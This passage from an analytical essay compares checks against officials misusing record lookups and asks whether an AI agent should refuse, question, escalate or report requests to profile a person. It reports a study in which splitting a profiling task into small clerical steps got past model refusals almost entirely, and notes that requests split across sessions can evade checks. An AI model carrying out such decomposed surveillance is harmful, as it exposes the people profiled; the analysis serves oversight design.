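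In Estonia, officials may request someone's health records only for a proceeding that requires them. But TEHIK, the agency that holds the records, admitted that it released them almost automatically, without checking that a proceeding existed, as Tähismaa (2026) reports in *Politsei saab inimeste terviseandmeid kätte lihtsa päringuga ja salaja*.

A genuine case doesn't justify access to every record. In September 2025, Estonian police reviewing a firearms licence after an incident involving drug intoxication obtained an ambulance record from TEHIK. *Estonia's Patient Privacy Breach* (Teige, 2026) reports that TEHIK acknowledged in November 2026 that it had lacked a sufficient legal basis for releasing the record. Confirming that the case existed would not have stopped the request, because the proceeding was genuine. The police force's own review also missed the problem, according to *Watchdog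 Warns Police Over Patient Records* (Teige, 2026). Estonia's data protection regulator has since told officers to establish what they need, which law lets them ask for it, and whether a narrower question would do, all matters of judgement that comparing case numbers can't settle.

The system also can't match every lookup to a case beforehand. An officer at the roadside has no case yet, and a detective tracing an unknown car can't put the owner's name in the case file before looking it up. The system could instead allow the lookup at once, search for a matching case overnight, and send a supervisor any lookup still unmatched after, say, three days. This would make the check much easier for officers to work with, but B would have the woman's address for three days before anyone questioned him.

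Exceptions for urgent work can also become routine. Many hospital systems let staff authorise themselves to open a file in an emergency. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cite a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way, and about 45% of the system's users had done so. When an override is that common, using it is very weak evidence of misuse.

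A false case number might even increase the harm. Flock is cutting the standard period for which it keeps plate data from a month to a week, but it will keep data longer when an officer ties a search to a case number. The ACLU points out that it isn't yet clear which data the longer period will cover. If it covers everything a search returns, a stalker who entered a false number would preserve a record of his target's movements that the system would otherwise delete.

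### Explanation-based auditing

Software can look for the reason for a lookup in the organisation's other records, rather than rely on staff to give one. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) presents a method for hospitals that searches for a chain of records leading from the patient to the employee who opened the patient's file.

In their example, the log shows that Dr Dave opened the files of two patients, Alice and Bob. The hospital's database also shows that Alice had an appointment with Dave, that Bob had an appointment with Dr Mike, and that Dave and Mike both work in paediatrics. This gives two chains:

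- Alice → appointment → Dave
- Bob → appointment → Mike → paediatrics → Dave

Both accesses therefore have an explanation. If Dave worked in another department, Bob's appointment would explain why somebody opened his file, but not why Dave did.

The software can find general types of chain by itself. It starts with the links that lead from a patient, adds one link at a time, and drops any type that fits fewer than 1% of the accesses. Dropping these types early loses nothing useful, because lengthening a chain can never make it fit more accesses. In six days of records, the software found 277 types, few enough for an administrator to read and approve.

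Real databases lack many of the links. For example, a hospital books an appointment with a doctor but not with the nurse who assists. Fabbri and LeFevre filled some of these gaps by inferring teams from the log, assuming that employees who often open the same files work together. A file that only two people opened adds 1/4 to the strength of the connection between them, while one that 100 people opened adds only 1/10,000, so a widely opened file, such as a celebrity's, hardly affects the result.

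They tested the method on a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, in which 12,000 employees made about 4.5 million accesses to the files of 124,000 patients:

| Accesses | Links allowed | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Appointment, visit or document involving the employee, or an earlier access by the same employee | 90% |
| All, on the last day | The same, plus teams | Over 94% |
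| First accesses only | Appointment, visit or document involving the employee | 11% |
| First accesses, on the last day | Direct links, including laboratory, medication and radiology orders | 34% |
| First accesses, on the last day | Longer chains, including teams | About 73% |

The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on repeat accesses, because the method treats an access as explained if the same employee has opened the same file before. The log contains about 500,000 distinct employee-patient pairs, so about 89% of the 4.5 million accesses were repeats. First accesses are much harder to explain, and they matter more for detecting misuse.

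Some explanations also fit a lookup only by chance. Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real accesses with an equal number of fake ones that paired random employees with random patients. When they used team links with appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the explained first accesses were real. When they added laboratory, medication and radiology orders, the figure fell to 66%, so about a third were random pairs. Real misuse may be harder to tell from legitimate access than these random pairs, because people tend to snoop on those they know, and hospital staff often know other staff.

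### The unexplained remainder

Six per cent of 4.5 million weekly accesses is 270,000, far too many for people to investigate. Many of these unexplained accesses were probably proper. The departments with the most included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital.

If the method left 6% of the 4 million lookups unexplained, reviewers would have 240,000 to check each year. Even if these included all 240 improper lookups, only one in 1,000 would be misuse. That is worse than the anomaly detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, where one flag in 186 was correct.

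The two methods would work much better together. If the detector examined only the unexplained lookups and kept the same rates, it would raise about 2,400 false alarms and 216 true ones, so about one flag in 12 would be correct. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the detector is more likely to flag a proper lookup when it has no recorded explanation.

Google's Facade uses a related idea, but it statistically estimates how well an employee and a record fit together. A reviewer can check whether an explanation such as "Bob had an appointment with Mike, who works with Dave" is true, but a suspicion score of 0.8 gives them little to investigate.

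More recent work extends the idea to records that several organisations share. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, simulated eight hospitals and clinics sharing a records system. The anomaly detector relied most on whether the employee worked outside the patient's main provider. Hoang recommends including referrals in access logs so that reviewers can tell a proper transfer of care from snooping.

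The simulation doesn't establish how well this works. According to the paper's abstract, simple rules caught every planted anomaly in a set of 500 sessions, but according to its results section, they caught none in that set and about 48% in a larger one. An isolation forest caught about 23% in the smaller set and about 9% in the larger. The planted anomalies included access from another provider without a referral, so it isn't surprising that a mismatch between providers was informative.

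### Whether police work leaves similar links

Much police work leaves links in records. A dispatch record connects an officer to an address, a case file connects a detective to suspects and witnesses, and a custody record connects officers and suspects to an arrest. Software could probably use these links to explain many lookups, as Fabbri and LeFevre did.

Patrol work leaves few records to check a lookup against. An officer who checks the plate of a car with a broken light, finds nothing wrong and drives on may leave no record except the lookup itself. The patrol car's location could help, because a plate check is more plausible if a camera or a traffic stop places both cars on the same street. Requiring officers to document every check would improve audits but leave less time for patrol.

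If a short note counted as a link, B could also justify a lookup himself by writing that he had seen the woman speeding and then opening her records. The method is safer if it counts only links that someone else created, such as a dispatcher's call or a supervisor's assignment. The IRS has a similar rule that work should reach an employee through an official channel.

Team links carry a more serious risk in a police force. Suppose the woman reports B for harassment and one of his squad takes the report. The database would then link her to B through the report, the colleague who took it and their squad, so every lookup B made of her would look legitimate. The force would have to exclude team links in any case where the official is a party.

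### Repeat lookups and a same-night warning

Treating every repeat lookup as explained by an earlier one would also excuse all but the first of official C's 2,000 searches for the car. A safer rule is to count a repeat as explained only if the first lookup was explained.

Evidence from a hospital suggests that checking the reason for a lookup matters in practice. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom monitoring software had caught opening the records of patients they weren't treating. That night, 219 of them received an email warning that the system had identified them, and the other 225 received nothing. Over seven months in 2018, four people in the warned group (2%) did it again, compared with 90 in the unwarned group (40%).

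The unwarned employees made 326 further improper accesses, 313 of them involving the same patient as the employee's first. A rule that excused repeat lookups of the same patient would have missed 96% of the further accesses.

The warning took little effort, and the difference was very large. The hospital postponed all discipline until the trial ended, so punishment doesn't explain the difference. But the trial covered only one medical centre, and one of the three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software. Some of the warned employees may also have switched to methods the software couldn't detect, such as asking a colleague to look.

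A warning like this would probably work well against someone like C, who has to keep searching. It would do much less against B, who could collect all 12 records in an afternoon, before the evening's email arrived.

### Relationship checks

Another kind of check looks for a personal connection between the official and the person searched for. Imprivata (2015), a software vendor, says typical hospital rules flag an employee who opens the record of a neighbour, a colleague in the same department or someone with the same surname. It adds that most accesses reviewers examine prove appropriate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) found that researchers had done little to test whether such rules identify misuse.

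Surnames are a particularly crude signal. If one person in 200 shares an official's surname, an official who makes 400 proper lookups a month will, on average, look up two people with that surname by chance. B's former partner probably never shared his surname and no longer shares his address, so matching on either would probably miss the connection.

The state holds better evidence of past relationships, including old addresses, joint tax returns, jointly owned cars, children's birth records and protection orders. Software that compared these records could have connected the Kentucky officer to the mother of his child. It might have found nothing in the Milwaukee case, where the officer searched for a woman he was dating and her former partner. It would also usually miss political rivals and journalists, because official records don't document grudges.

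When the data exists, a relationship check, unlike counting, can work on the first lookup, before B has learned anything. A false alarm also does little harm, because an officer with a proper reason to look up a former wife can usually ask a colleague to do it. But B could ask a colleague too, as the deputy in Hall County, Georgia, did, and the check would then compare the woman with the colleague instead of B.

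This check poses a much greater privacy risk than the others. A list of everyone an official has married, lived with or had children with is a profile of the official and of those other people. Anyone able to search it could easily find a colleague's former partner. The agency could reduce the danger by having software compare the records during each lookup, return only a yes or no, and keep nothing else.

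A narrower design would let the woman register B's name. The system would need to store only that B may not open her records. This would protect her even if she and B had never lived together, and a journalist could use it to block an officer they had written about from their records. But it would work only for people who already suspected somebody, and it would reveal to whoever ran the list that she was afraid of B.

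### Random review

Reviewers can also pick lookups at random and ask officials to justify them. This requires no theory about what misuse looks like. If reviewers check each lookup with probability *p*, the chance that they check at least one of an official's *k* improper lookups is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The formula works because each lookup escapes review with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. If reviewers check 1% of lookups, they have an 11% chance of checking at least one of B's 12. If B uses an AI agent, the chance falls to 1% when the log records his request as a single entry and rises to 33% when it records all 40 of the agent's retrievals.

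A reviewer can check an improper lookup without recognising it as misuse. A reviewer who draws one of B's 12 lookups sees a single address search marked "follow-up enquiry". If reviewers recognise an improper lookup only 30% of the time, the chance of catching B falls from 11% to about 3.5%.

Random review is also a slow way to find misuse. A 1% sample of 4 million lookups is 40,000, and at a base rate of 0.006%, only two or three of them would be improper. At ten minutes per lookup, reviewing the sample would take about 6,700 hours. The main benefits of random review are that no official can be certain of avoiding it and that it can help estimate how common misuse is.

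The agency can get much more from the same hours by reviewing profiles instead of single lookups. Suppose it lists every case in which an official gathered at least six kinds of record on one person during a year, and the list has 10,000 entries, mostly from detectives. If each takes an hour to check, 6,700 hours would cover about two-thirds of them. The agency could also spend the time on 1% of its 11,000 officials and check everything they looked up. The chance that reviewers examine some of the misuse would then be:

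| What reviewers examine | B searching by hand | B using an agent, with one log entry | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of log entries | 11% | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 1% of officials | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two-thirds of profiles | 67% | 0% | 0% |

Reviewing profiles raises the chance of examining B's searches sixfold, and the reviewer sees all 12 records together. This review misses C, who has a depth of 1. It also misses B's AI request unless the log lists the kinds of record the agent opened. If the log does, the chance of examining the request is again 67%. B could still avoid the list by looking up the woman's relatives instead, unless the agency grouped people by household.

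### Letting people see who opened their records

The person whose record was searched often knows facts that aren't in the log, for example that the officer who looked up her address used to live with her.

The best-known system built on this idea is Estonia's Data Tracker, which has been available on the state's online portal since 2017. Justice minister Liisa Pakosta says it has helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). This is evidence that the tracker catches some misuse, but it doesn't show how many people check their logs or how much misuse they overlook.

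Officials may also behave better because they know that people can check. In Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, Maarja Kirss of Estonia's data protection inspectorate gives the example of a doctor who reads the file of a neighbour who isn't a patient. Fines are typically no more than €100, and Kirss attributes the deterrent effect to people's awareness that the system records what they do. That seems plausible, and the hospital email trial supports it indirectly, but Kirss doesn't compare misuse before and after the tracker.

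This kind of system can help detect a profile that an agency's own audit might miss. If B gathered 12 kinds of record about the woman from several agencies, no single agency's log would show all of them, but her own page could if every agency reported to it.

Joining Estonia's data tracker has been voluntary, and only 22 of more than 300 state databases have connected, Tähismaa (2026) reports in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*. Each database's owner has to build the connection itself, using a protocol from the Information System Authority, whose *Data tracker* page describes the arrangement. On 26 November 2026, the government approved a bill that would make the tracker compulsory and extend it to databases used by the police and the security service, but Parliament has not yet passed it.

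The ministry has already shown that it can enforce such a rule. It gave investigators automated access to bank data on the condition that people could see the inquiries from 1 October 2026. The tax authority and bailiffs connected to the tracker in time, but the police and the security service did not, so the ministry ordered their access closed, as Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026) describes. Estonia's justice chancellor had earlier found that agencies made tens of thousands of bank inquiries in 14 months and had criticised access without account holders' knowledge, according to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*.

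The head of the security service asked for its access back, according to Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026). He argued that the law doesn't require the service to use the tool for security work or for vetting people who will handle state secrets. He also said the service had switched off its queries for criminal cases and had adequate oversight.

### Delays, false alarms and missing names

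A suspect who saw that detectives had opened their bank records could move the money or leave the country, so the Estonian bill would let authorities temporarily withhold log entries where disclosure could compromise criminal proceedings or national security (Teige, 2026, *When Police Searches Stay Hidden*). Pakosta says people will receive notice once the proceedings end.

B could delay notice to the people he looks up by marking his searches as part of an investigation. To prevent that, someone other than B would have to confirm that the case is real, approve the delay and set its end date. Even then, a woman notified a year after B opened her address record would learn of it too late to protect herself.

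People also need to understand the entries they see in the logs of who viewed their data. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* describes automatic queries that appeared in Estonian logs as unexplained viewings. A person might see that a doctor had opened their data even though they hadn't had an appointment for some time. In *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System*, one patient recalled feeling uncomfortable because they couldn't tell why an unfamiliar health worker had opened their old reports. AI agents that fetch more than they need would add many more such entries.

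Fabbri and LeFevre originally proposed their method partly to help patients who don't recognize the names of staff who opened their records. Next to an unfamiliar nurse's name, a patient called Alice would see a sentence such as "Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave, and Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave". She could then concentrate on the accesses without an explanation.

The woman in the example also needs to know which officer looked. Tähismaa describes Estonia's tracker as showing who viewed the data, when and for what purpose. But *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a University of Tartu research outline, suggests it may not show the employee, the reason or exactly which data they queried. An entry that named only the police force would be of little use to her, but naming every officer could expose them to retaliation from people they investigate. A compromise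 would be to let her ask whether an official she names has opened her records.

Many people will never log in to check. *State Registry Data Access Notifications for Estonian eID Holders*, a University of Tartu thesis, set out to build a phone app that alerts people when a new entry appears. The alerts would suit someone worried about a particular official, but a person whose records are accessed every day for routine reasons would probably soon ignore them.

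### Public logs

In the United States, people have had to rely on logs that police departments release. The website Have I Been Flocked used these logs to reveal the searches in Milwaukee and Braselton. The site works only if the released log includes the plates. If a department removed them, outsiders could still count each officer's searches, but the woman in Braselton could not have found her plate.

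Publishing plates lets anyone, including suspects, see which cars police have searched for. A stalker could use the list to check whether his target has gone to the police. Replacing each plate with a scrambled code wouldn't help much. A plate with three letters and four digits has about 176 million possible values, so a computer could scramble them all and match the results to the published codes. A private page that requires people to prove their identity, like Estonia's, avoids this problem.

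A public plate-reader log can reveal breadth and repetition, but not B's other 11 kinds of record.

### Decoy records

An agency can also plant invented records as decoys and watch who opens them. No real task requires a decoy, so opening one is much better evidence of misuse than opening an ordinary record, though it isn't proof. Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026) note in *When Suspicion Adds Up* that honest staff can open a decoy by accident and that a careful insider may recognise and avoid it.

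They model how many decoys to use, how long to watch and how many contacts to require before an accusation. More decoys and longer monitoring catch more misusers, but they also give honest staff more chances to make mistakes. Requiring a second or third contact reduces false accusations if nothing else changes. That benefit can disappear if the agency adds decoys or extends the monitoring to catch as many misusers as before.

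Decoys are suited to catching people who browse. A curious clerk might open an invented file on a celebrity, and an official copying thousands of addresses would probably collect some fake ones. But B has a real woman in mind, so B has no reason to open a fake file.

### Which check sees which pattern

The table compares the checks on official A's 3,000 plates (breadth), official C's 2,000 searches for one car (repetition) and official B's 12 kinds of record on one person (depth).

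| Check | Breadth | Repetition | Depth | How B could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text or a menu of reasons | No | No | No | Enter a plausible reason |
| Case number matched to the person and official | Yes | Yes | Yes | Get assigned to a case that names her, or claim an emergency |
| Explanation-based auditing | Yes | Only if repeats don't explain themselves | Yes, where work leaves links | Create a link, or share a team with someone handling her case |
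| Relationship check | Rarely | If records show the relationship | If records show the relationship | Ask a colleague to search |
| Random review of log entries | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | 11% chance by hand, 1% as one AI request | Make fewer log entries |
| Random review of profiles | No | No | 67% chance if the log lists each kind of record | Search for her relatives instead |
| Letting people see their own log | If some of the 3,000 check | If the driver checks | If she checks and the databases report | Have the entries withheld as part of an investigation |
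| Public plate-reader log | Yes | Yes | No | Use other databases |
| Decoy records | Sometimes | No | No | Search only for real people |

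## Whether the AI tool should refuse, question or report a request for a profile

Most of the checks so far rely on the access log or on records that somebody else keeps. If official B uses an AI agent, the agent also receives his request in plain English before it opens any record about his former partner. It could then refuse, ask why he wants the profile, or alert someone, which a counter showing 412 lookups cannot do. But receiving the request helps only if the agent follows a rule that covers B and the agent can distinguish him from a detective.

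### Developers' rules on tracking and profiling

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has more detailed rules on profiling than OpenAI or Google. The latest version, which it published in October 2026 and which took effect on 12 November, draws partly on surveillance misuse that the company had seen over the past year, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Three of the bans in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* matter most here:

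- Tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, movements, communications or associations. The ban extends to analysis of data that someone has already collected, and to monitoring in police investigations.
- Compiling dossiers or combining personal information in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone.
- Gaining access without permission to private information, such as health data or contact details that aren't public.

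None of these bans depends on the number of people affected, so a single profile can violate them. A separate guide, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, applies similar limits to agents.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid users to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without those people's authorisation. The closest rule in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that tracks or monitors people without their consent. That would probably cover a list of places the woman's car has been, but whether it covers her tax return is less clear. Google also bans violations of privacy rights, and allows exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

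Most of these rules, if applied literally, would stop a detective as well as B, because suspects rarely consent to an investigation. Police therefore need special terms. Anthropic may tailor its limits to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its own review and approval before anyone uses its models for police, intelligence or national security work, and each approval covers only a particular partner, use and set of conditions.

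Such an approval applies to an agency and a type of work. If OpenAI approved a police force's use of an agent in criminal investigations, the approval would cover the detective's profile but not B's, yet both requests would arrive through the same approved system. The developer could ask questions afterwards, and Anthropic's terms for US government customers who buy through a reseller require them to answer reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. That might help after a complaint, but it wouldn't stop B from getting the woman's address.

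### The dispute over "mass" surveillance

The best-known limits on government surveillance with AI come from the developers' 2026 dealings with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop a limit on mass domestic surveillance from the company's contracts. He explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that AI can automatically turn scattered, harmless-looking data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" at massive scale.

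In the aggregation argument, Amodei describes a harm of depth, and B would do that harm to his former partner. But the limit Amodei defended applies to mass surveillance, and one profile is not "mass" in any ordinary sense.

The department wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use, and it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September, an appeals court upheld the resulting ban on military contracts (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges split 2–1, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

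OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the day after Amodei's statement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "mass domestic surveillance" among the company's red lines. On 2 March, OpenAI published an added clause that bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals". The clause is stricter in that it isn't limited to "mass" surveillance, so it could protect a single American.

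Tech Policy Press asked what "deliberate" and "intentional" mean for Americans whose data turns up incidentally in a large collection. That question may expose a gap for broad searches, but hardly for deep ones, since compiling a profile of a named woman is deliberate. A bigger problem for her is that the ban begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a court might read the ban as forbidding only what the law already forbids. The clause also binds only the defence department, so it doesn't cover a police officer.

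Google's agreement followed in April. Under its terms, the Pentagon should not use the system for mass surveillance within the US or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to The Next Web. The quoted phrase might apply to both uses, which would allow mass surveillance if a person supervised it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

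OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) explains that the principles OpenAI published in July for its government work cover police as well as the military. Under the heading of mass domestic surveillance, they list several things an official could do to one person, including unauthorised collection or analysis of data and retaliation against people for exercising their rights. B's profile would be unauthorised, and a profile of a critical journalist could be retaliation. However, the same entry defines domestic mass surveillance as something a government does to people within its jurisdiction. It gives no number at which surveillance becomes "mass", and it leaves open whether an official who defies his own agency counts as the government.

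| Limit | Worded around "mass"? | Covers B's profile of one person? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general policy | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's general policies | No | Yes |
| Google's general policy | No | The tracking of her car, less clearly the rest |
| OpenAI's principles for government work | In the heading only | Probably, as unauthorised collection |
| OpenAI's clause of 2 March | No | Only if B worked for the defence department and she were a US person |
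| Google's defence contract | Yes | Probably not |
| The limit Anthropic sought in its defence contracts | Yes | Probably not |

A contract that allows "all lawful purposes" might not exclude B's profile without a special clause, because whether the profile is unlawful could depend on which state he works in and what he does with it. The contract would exclude a tax clerk's browsing of a neighbour's return, which is a federal crime. A police search like Van Buren's is harder to classify, because it broke his department's policy but not the federal hacking law.

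The "mass" limits were a response to what a government might do as policy, so they unsurprisingly fit B badly. The developers' general policies fit him much better. An agency that negotiates its own terms should therefore check that it hasn't replaced a rule about individuals with one about populations.

### How often models refuse

A written rule doesn't stop anyone unless the model, or the software around it, acts on it. Chen and colleagues, who built the agent that profiles people from public sources, also recorded how often AI models and products refused to profile the 30 researchers in their main experiment:

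| Set-up | Models or products tested | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model without web search | 5 | 0% to 97% |
| Model with web search | 5 | 0% for all five |
| Model with web search and extended reasoning | 5 | 0% for all five |
| Deep-research products, which run many searches and write a report | 5 | 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0% for the other four |
| The researchers' own agent | 4 | 3% to 30% |

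Models refused most often when they could do the least harm. Qwen3 Coder refused 29 of 30 requests without web search, perhaps partly because it had no information to report, but refused none with web search.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are the most useful for an agency. The model refused every request when used as a deep-research product, but only one in 30 when used inside the researchers' agent. The agent breaks the work into small steps, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, and each step looks like clerical work on its own.

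Chen and colleagues then added an instruction telling the models to refuse privacy-related tasks. They tested four models on four steps of the process, with 389 to 510 trials for three of the steps and 586 for the other. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the instruction blocked nothing. The exception was GPT-4o at the step that draws conclusions, where the instruction blocked about 7% of trials. This figure may overstate the refusals, because the researchers also counted badly formatted answers as successes for the instruction.

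If a police force bought an agent built this way, an instruction to each model would therefore be a weak safeguard. A check on B's whole request, before the software divides it up, could use much more information.

These figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and current ones may refuse more or less often. The experiment also measured how often models refuse, not how well they choose what to refuse. For example, a product that refused every request would stop B, but no detective could use it either.

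### Two requests in the same words

Suppose a detective and B each ask the agent to compile everything the department holds on a named woman, including her current address, who shares it and where her car has been. The detective's request is about a woman he suspects of handling stolen goods, and B's is about a woman he used to live with.

If the agent receives only these words, it has no basis for treating the two officials differently, so on average it will refuse the same share of requests from misusers as from detectives. Suppose officials make 10,000 profile requests a year and 20 of them are misuse. If the agent refused half of all requests, it would block about 10 improper requests and 4,990 proper ones.

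Several facts could separate the two officials, but the model usually lacks most of them:

| Fact | Detective | B | What the model usually has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case link | An open case names the woman | No case names her | Whatever the official types, unless the agency connects the case system |
| Role | Investigates property crime | Patrols a district | Perhaps a username, but no list of duties |
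| Relationship | None | Former partner | Nothing, unless B mentions it |
| Kinds of record asked for | Vehicles, addresses, associates | The same, and perhaps her calls to the police | The full list, but no fixed standard for what a case needs |
| Earlier requests | Other suspects in the same case | The same woman, several times | Only the current session, unless the software keeps older ones |

The only fact available to the model from the start is which kinds of record are requested, and this is a weak sign of misuse. A detective tracing stolen goods needs records of cars and addresses and would rarely need a medical record. But a detective investigating threats against the woman might properly want records of her earlier calls to the police, which B also wants.

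Follow-up questions may reveal more about B's purpose. Once the profile is ready, B might ask who the man at the woman's address is and when she is home alone. A detective planning an arrest could also ask when she is likely to be home, but would have less reason to care whether she has a new boyfriend. The access log doesn't record these questions. The agent has to work out the answers, so it can stop at that point, or at least record what it inferred.

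B could avoid this by asking for less at a time. If he requested the address on Monday and the car sightings on Thursday, in separate sessions, a model with no record of the earlier session would receive two ordinary requests. FBI analysts could once avoid the attorney's approval required for large batches in much the same way. To prevent this, the agency would have to keep a record of each official's requests and give the agent all of those about the same person.

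### Comply and log

The agent could simply compile the profile and keep the wording of the request with a list of every record it opened. This would not delay detectives, and nobody would face an accusation because a model had misread a sentence. If B knew that the system kept his exact words, he might hesitate to type them.

Logging doesn't stop B from getting the address. A reviewer who reads his request a week later can help to discipline him, but can't make the woman's new home secret again. Logging also does little unless somebody reads the log. It is a reasonable response to a request for a single record, such as whether a car is insured, but a poor one to a request for everything about a named person.

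### Ask for a reason

An agent can ask better questions than a form. If B types "investigation", it can ask which investigation, how the woman is involved and why the case requires her home address. It can also provide only part of a profile, so an officer who says he needs to return a lost wallet could get an address without the car sightings or the names of the people who live there.

B can lie about his reason. If he said that the woman was a witness, a model that judges only whether a story is plausible would probably accept it. He could also try one reason after another until something worked, which is harder to do with a suspicious colleague. The agency can keep the failed attempts as evidence. If he described the same woman as a witness, then a suspect, then a missing person within ten minutes, that record would be better evidence of misuse than any count of his lookups.

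Asking officials why they want a profile works best when the software can check their answers against the case system. Otherwise, it mainly stops people who haven't prepared a reason.

### Require a second person's approval

The agent could instead hold the profile until another person approves it. The FBI already has this kind of rule for searches for Americans in its Section 702 data. Full profiles are much rarer than single lookups, so the rule would take far less staff time if it covered only profiles. At ten minutes each, approving 10,000 profile requests a year would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one full-time job, while approving all 4 million lookups would take about 400 full-time jobs.

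The approver might have information the agent lacks, such as whom B used to live with. B would also have to lie to a person who could later testify about it. This response is also easier for an AI tool, which only has to recognise a request for a profile and doesn't have to judge whether the reason is good.

The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. A detective looking for a kidnapped child can't wait for an approver who is away, so the agency would need an emergency route. B could use it by falsely claiming an emergency. The agency could limit the damage by releasing only the data the emergency requires and reviewing every such case the next day.

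Approval can also become a formality. An approver who has seen 500 proper requests in a row may sign the next one without reading it, and a friend of B's may knowingly sign an improper one. If the agent chose the approver at random from another unit, B couldn't pick a friend, but the approver would be less likely to know about the relationship.

### Refuse

Refusal is easiest to defend when the request reveals the purpose. If B writes that he wants to know where his ex has moved and whether she is seeing anyone, the agent should refuse, and this would hinder hardly any proper police work. Some misusers would probably be this careless, since the Milwaukee, Shively and Orange City officers all left long records of searches under their own names.

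When nothing in a request shows whether it is misuse, refusing it obstructs investigations. Refusals may also lead agencies to switch suppliers. Gizmodo relayed a report that Anthropic's surveillance policy was broad and had fewer exceptions than its competitors'. A police force that was refused often could buy a tool that complied more often, and B would then use that tool.

Refusal also stops only the agent. B still has his login, and could spend an evening compiling the profile by hand.

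Some people object that a private company should not decide what a public officer may look up. The developers partly agree. Amodei accepts that the defence department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and OpenAI describes itself as neither elected nor a government oversight body. A developer also knows less than the agency about the officer, the case and the local law.

This objection is strongest when the developer and the agency disagree about policy, as Anthropic and the defence department did. It is much weaker in B's case, because his own department forbids the search too. An agent that blocks him is enforcing the department's rule, and the department could write that rule, decide what happens after a refusal and let a supervisor overrule the agent.

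It still matters who can switch the refusals off. OpenAI kept full discretion over its safeguards in its defence contract. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters on request, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. According to the headline of a companion story, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI "Designed to Rarely Say No".

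An agency may have good reasons to want fewer refusals in its authorised work. But turning off every check on profiles to achieve this would also remove one of the few obstacles B faces. The agency could ask the developer to keep a separate check for requests that name a person but aren't linked to a case.

### Report

A report can reach someone with the power to act, even if B goes on to search by hand. But the developers promise very little reporting in their published policies. Anthropic says it will tell the authorities about child sexual abuse material and about minors at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. OpenAI makes a similar commitment on child sexual abuse. Neither company promises to report an official who profiles a former partner. Anthropic may warn, restrict or suspend a user who breaks its rules, but suspending a whole police force's account would punish hundreds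 of officers for what B did.

False accusations are a serious risk. Suppose the agency connects the agent to its case files and staff records, and the agent then reports 90% of the 20 improper requests and 1% of the 9,980 proper ones. It would report 18 misusers and about 100 innocent officials, so only about 15% of its reports would be correct. These rates are invented, and the results would be much worse without the extra records.

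The agency can reduce the harm by treating a report as a request for review instead of an accusation. Similarly, Anthropic doesn't treat an automatic block by itself as a sign that a user has broken the rules. A reviewer who received B's exact words, his stated reason and the list of records could check within an hour whether a case existed, and an innocent detective would lose a few minutes and keep a clean record.

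Deciding who should receive a report is harder. Reports would normally go to a supervisor, but in Braselton and Holiday Hills the person accused of misuse was the police chief, so a report would have gone to him or to someone who worked for him. If a suspect learned that the agent had flagged his search for a particular woman, he might also blame her and become more dangerous.

Reports about profiles should therefore go to someone outside the official's chain of command, such as an inspector general or a state auditor. OpenAI similarly recommends that oversight officials have the authority and access to examine high-risk government uses, supported where necessary by audit logs and software that detects misuse. A village with a handful of officers has no such office, so the state would have to provide one.
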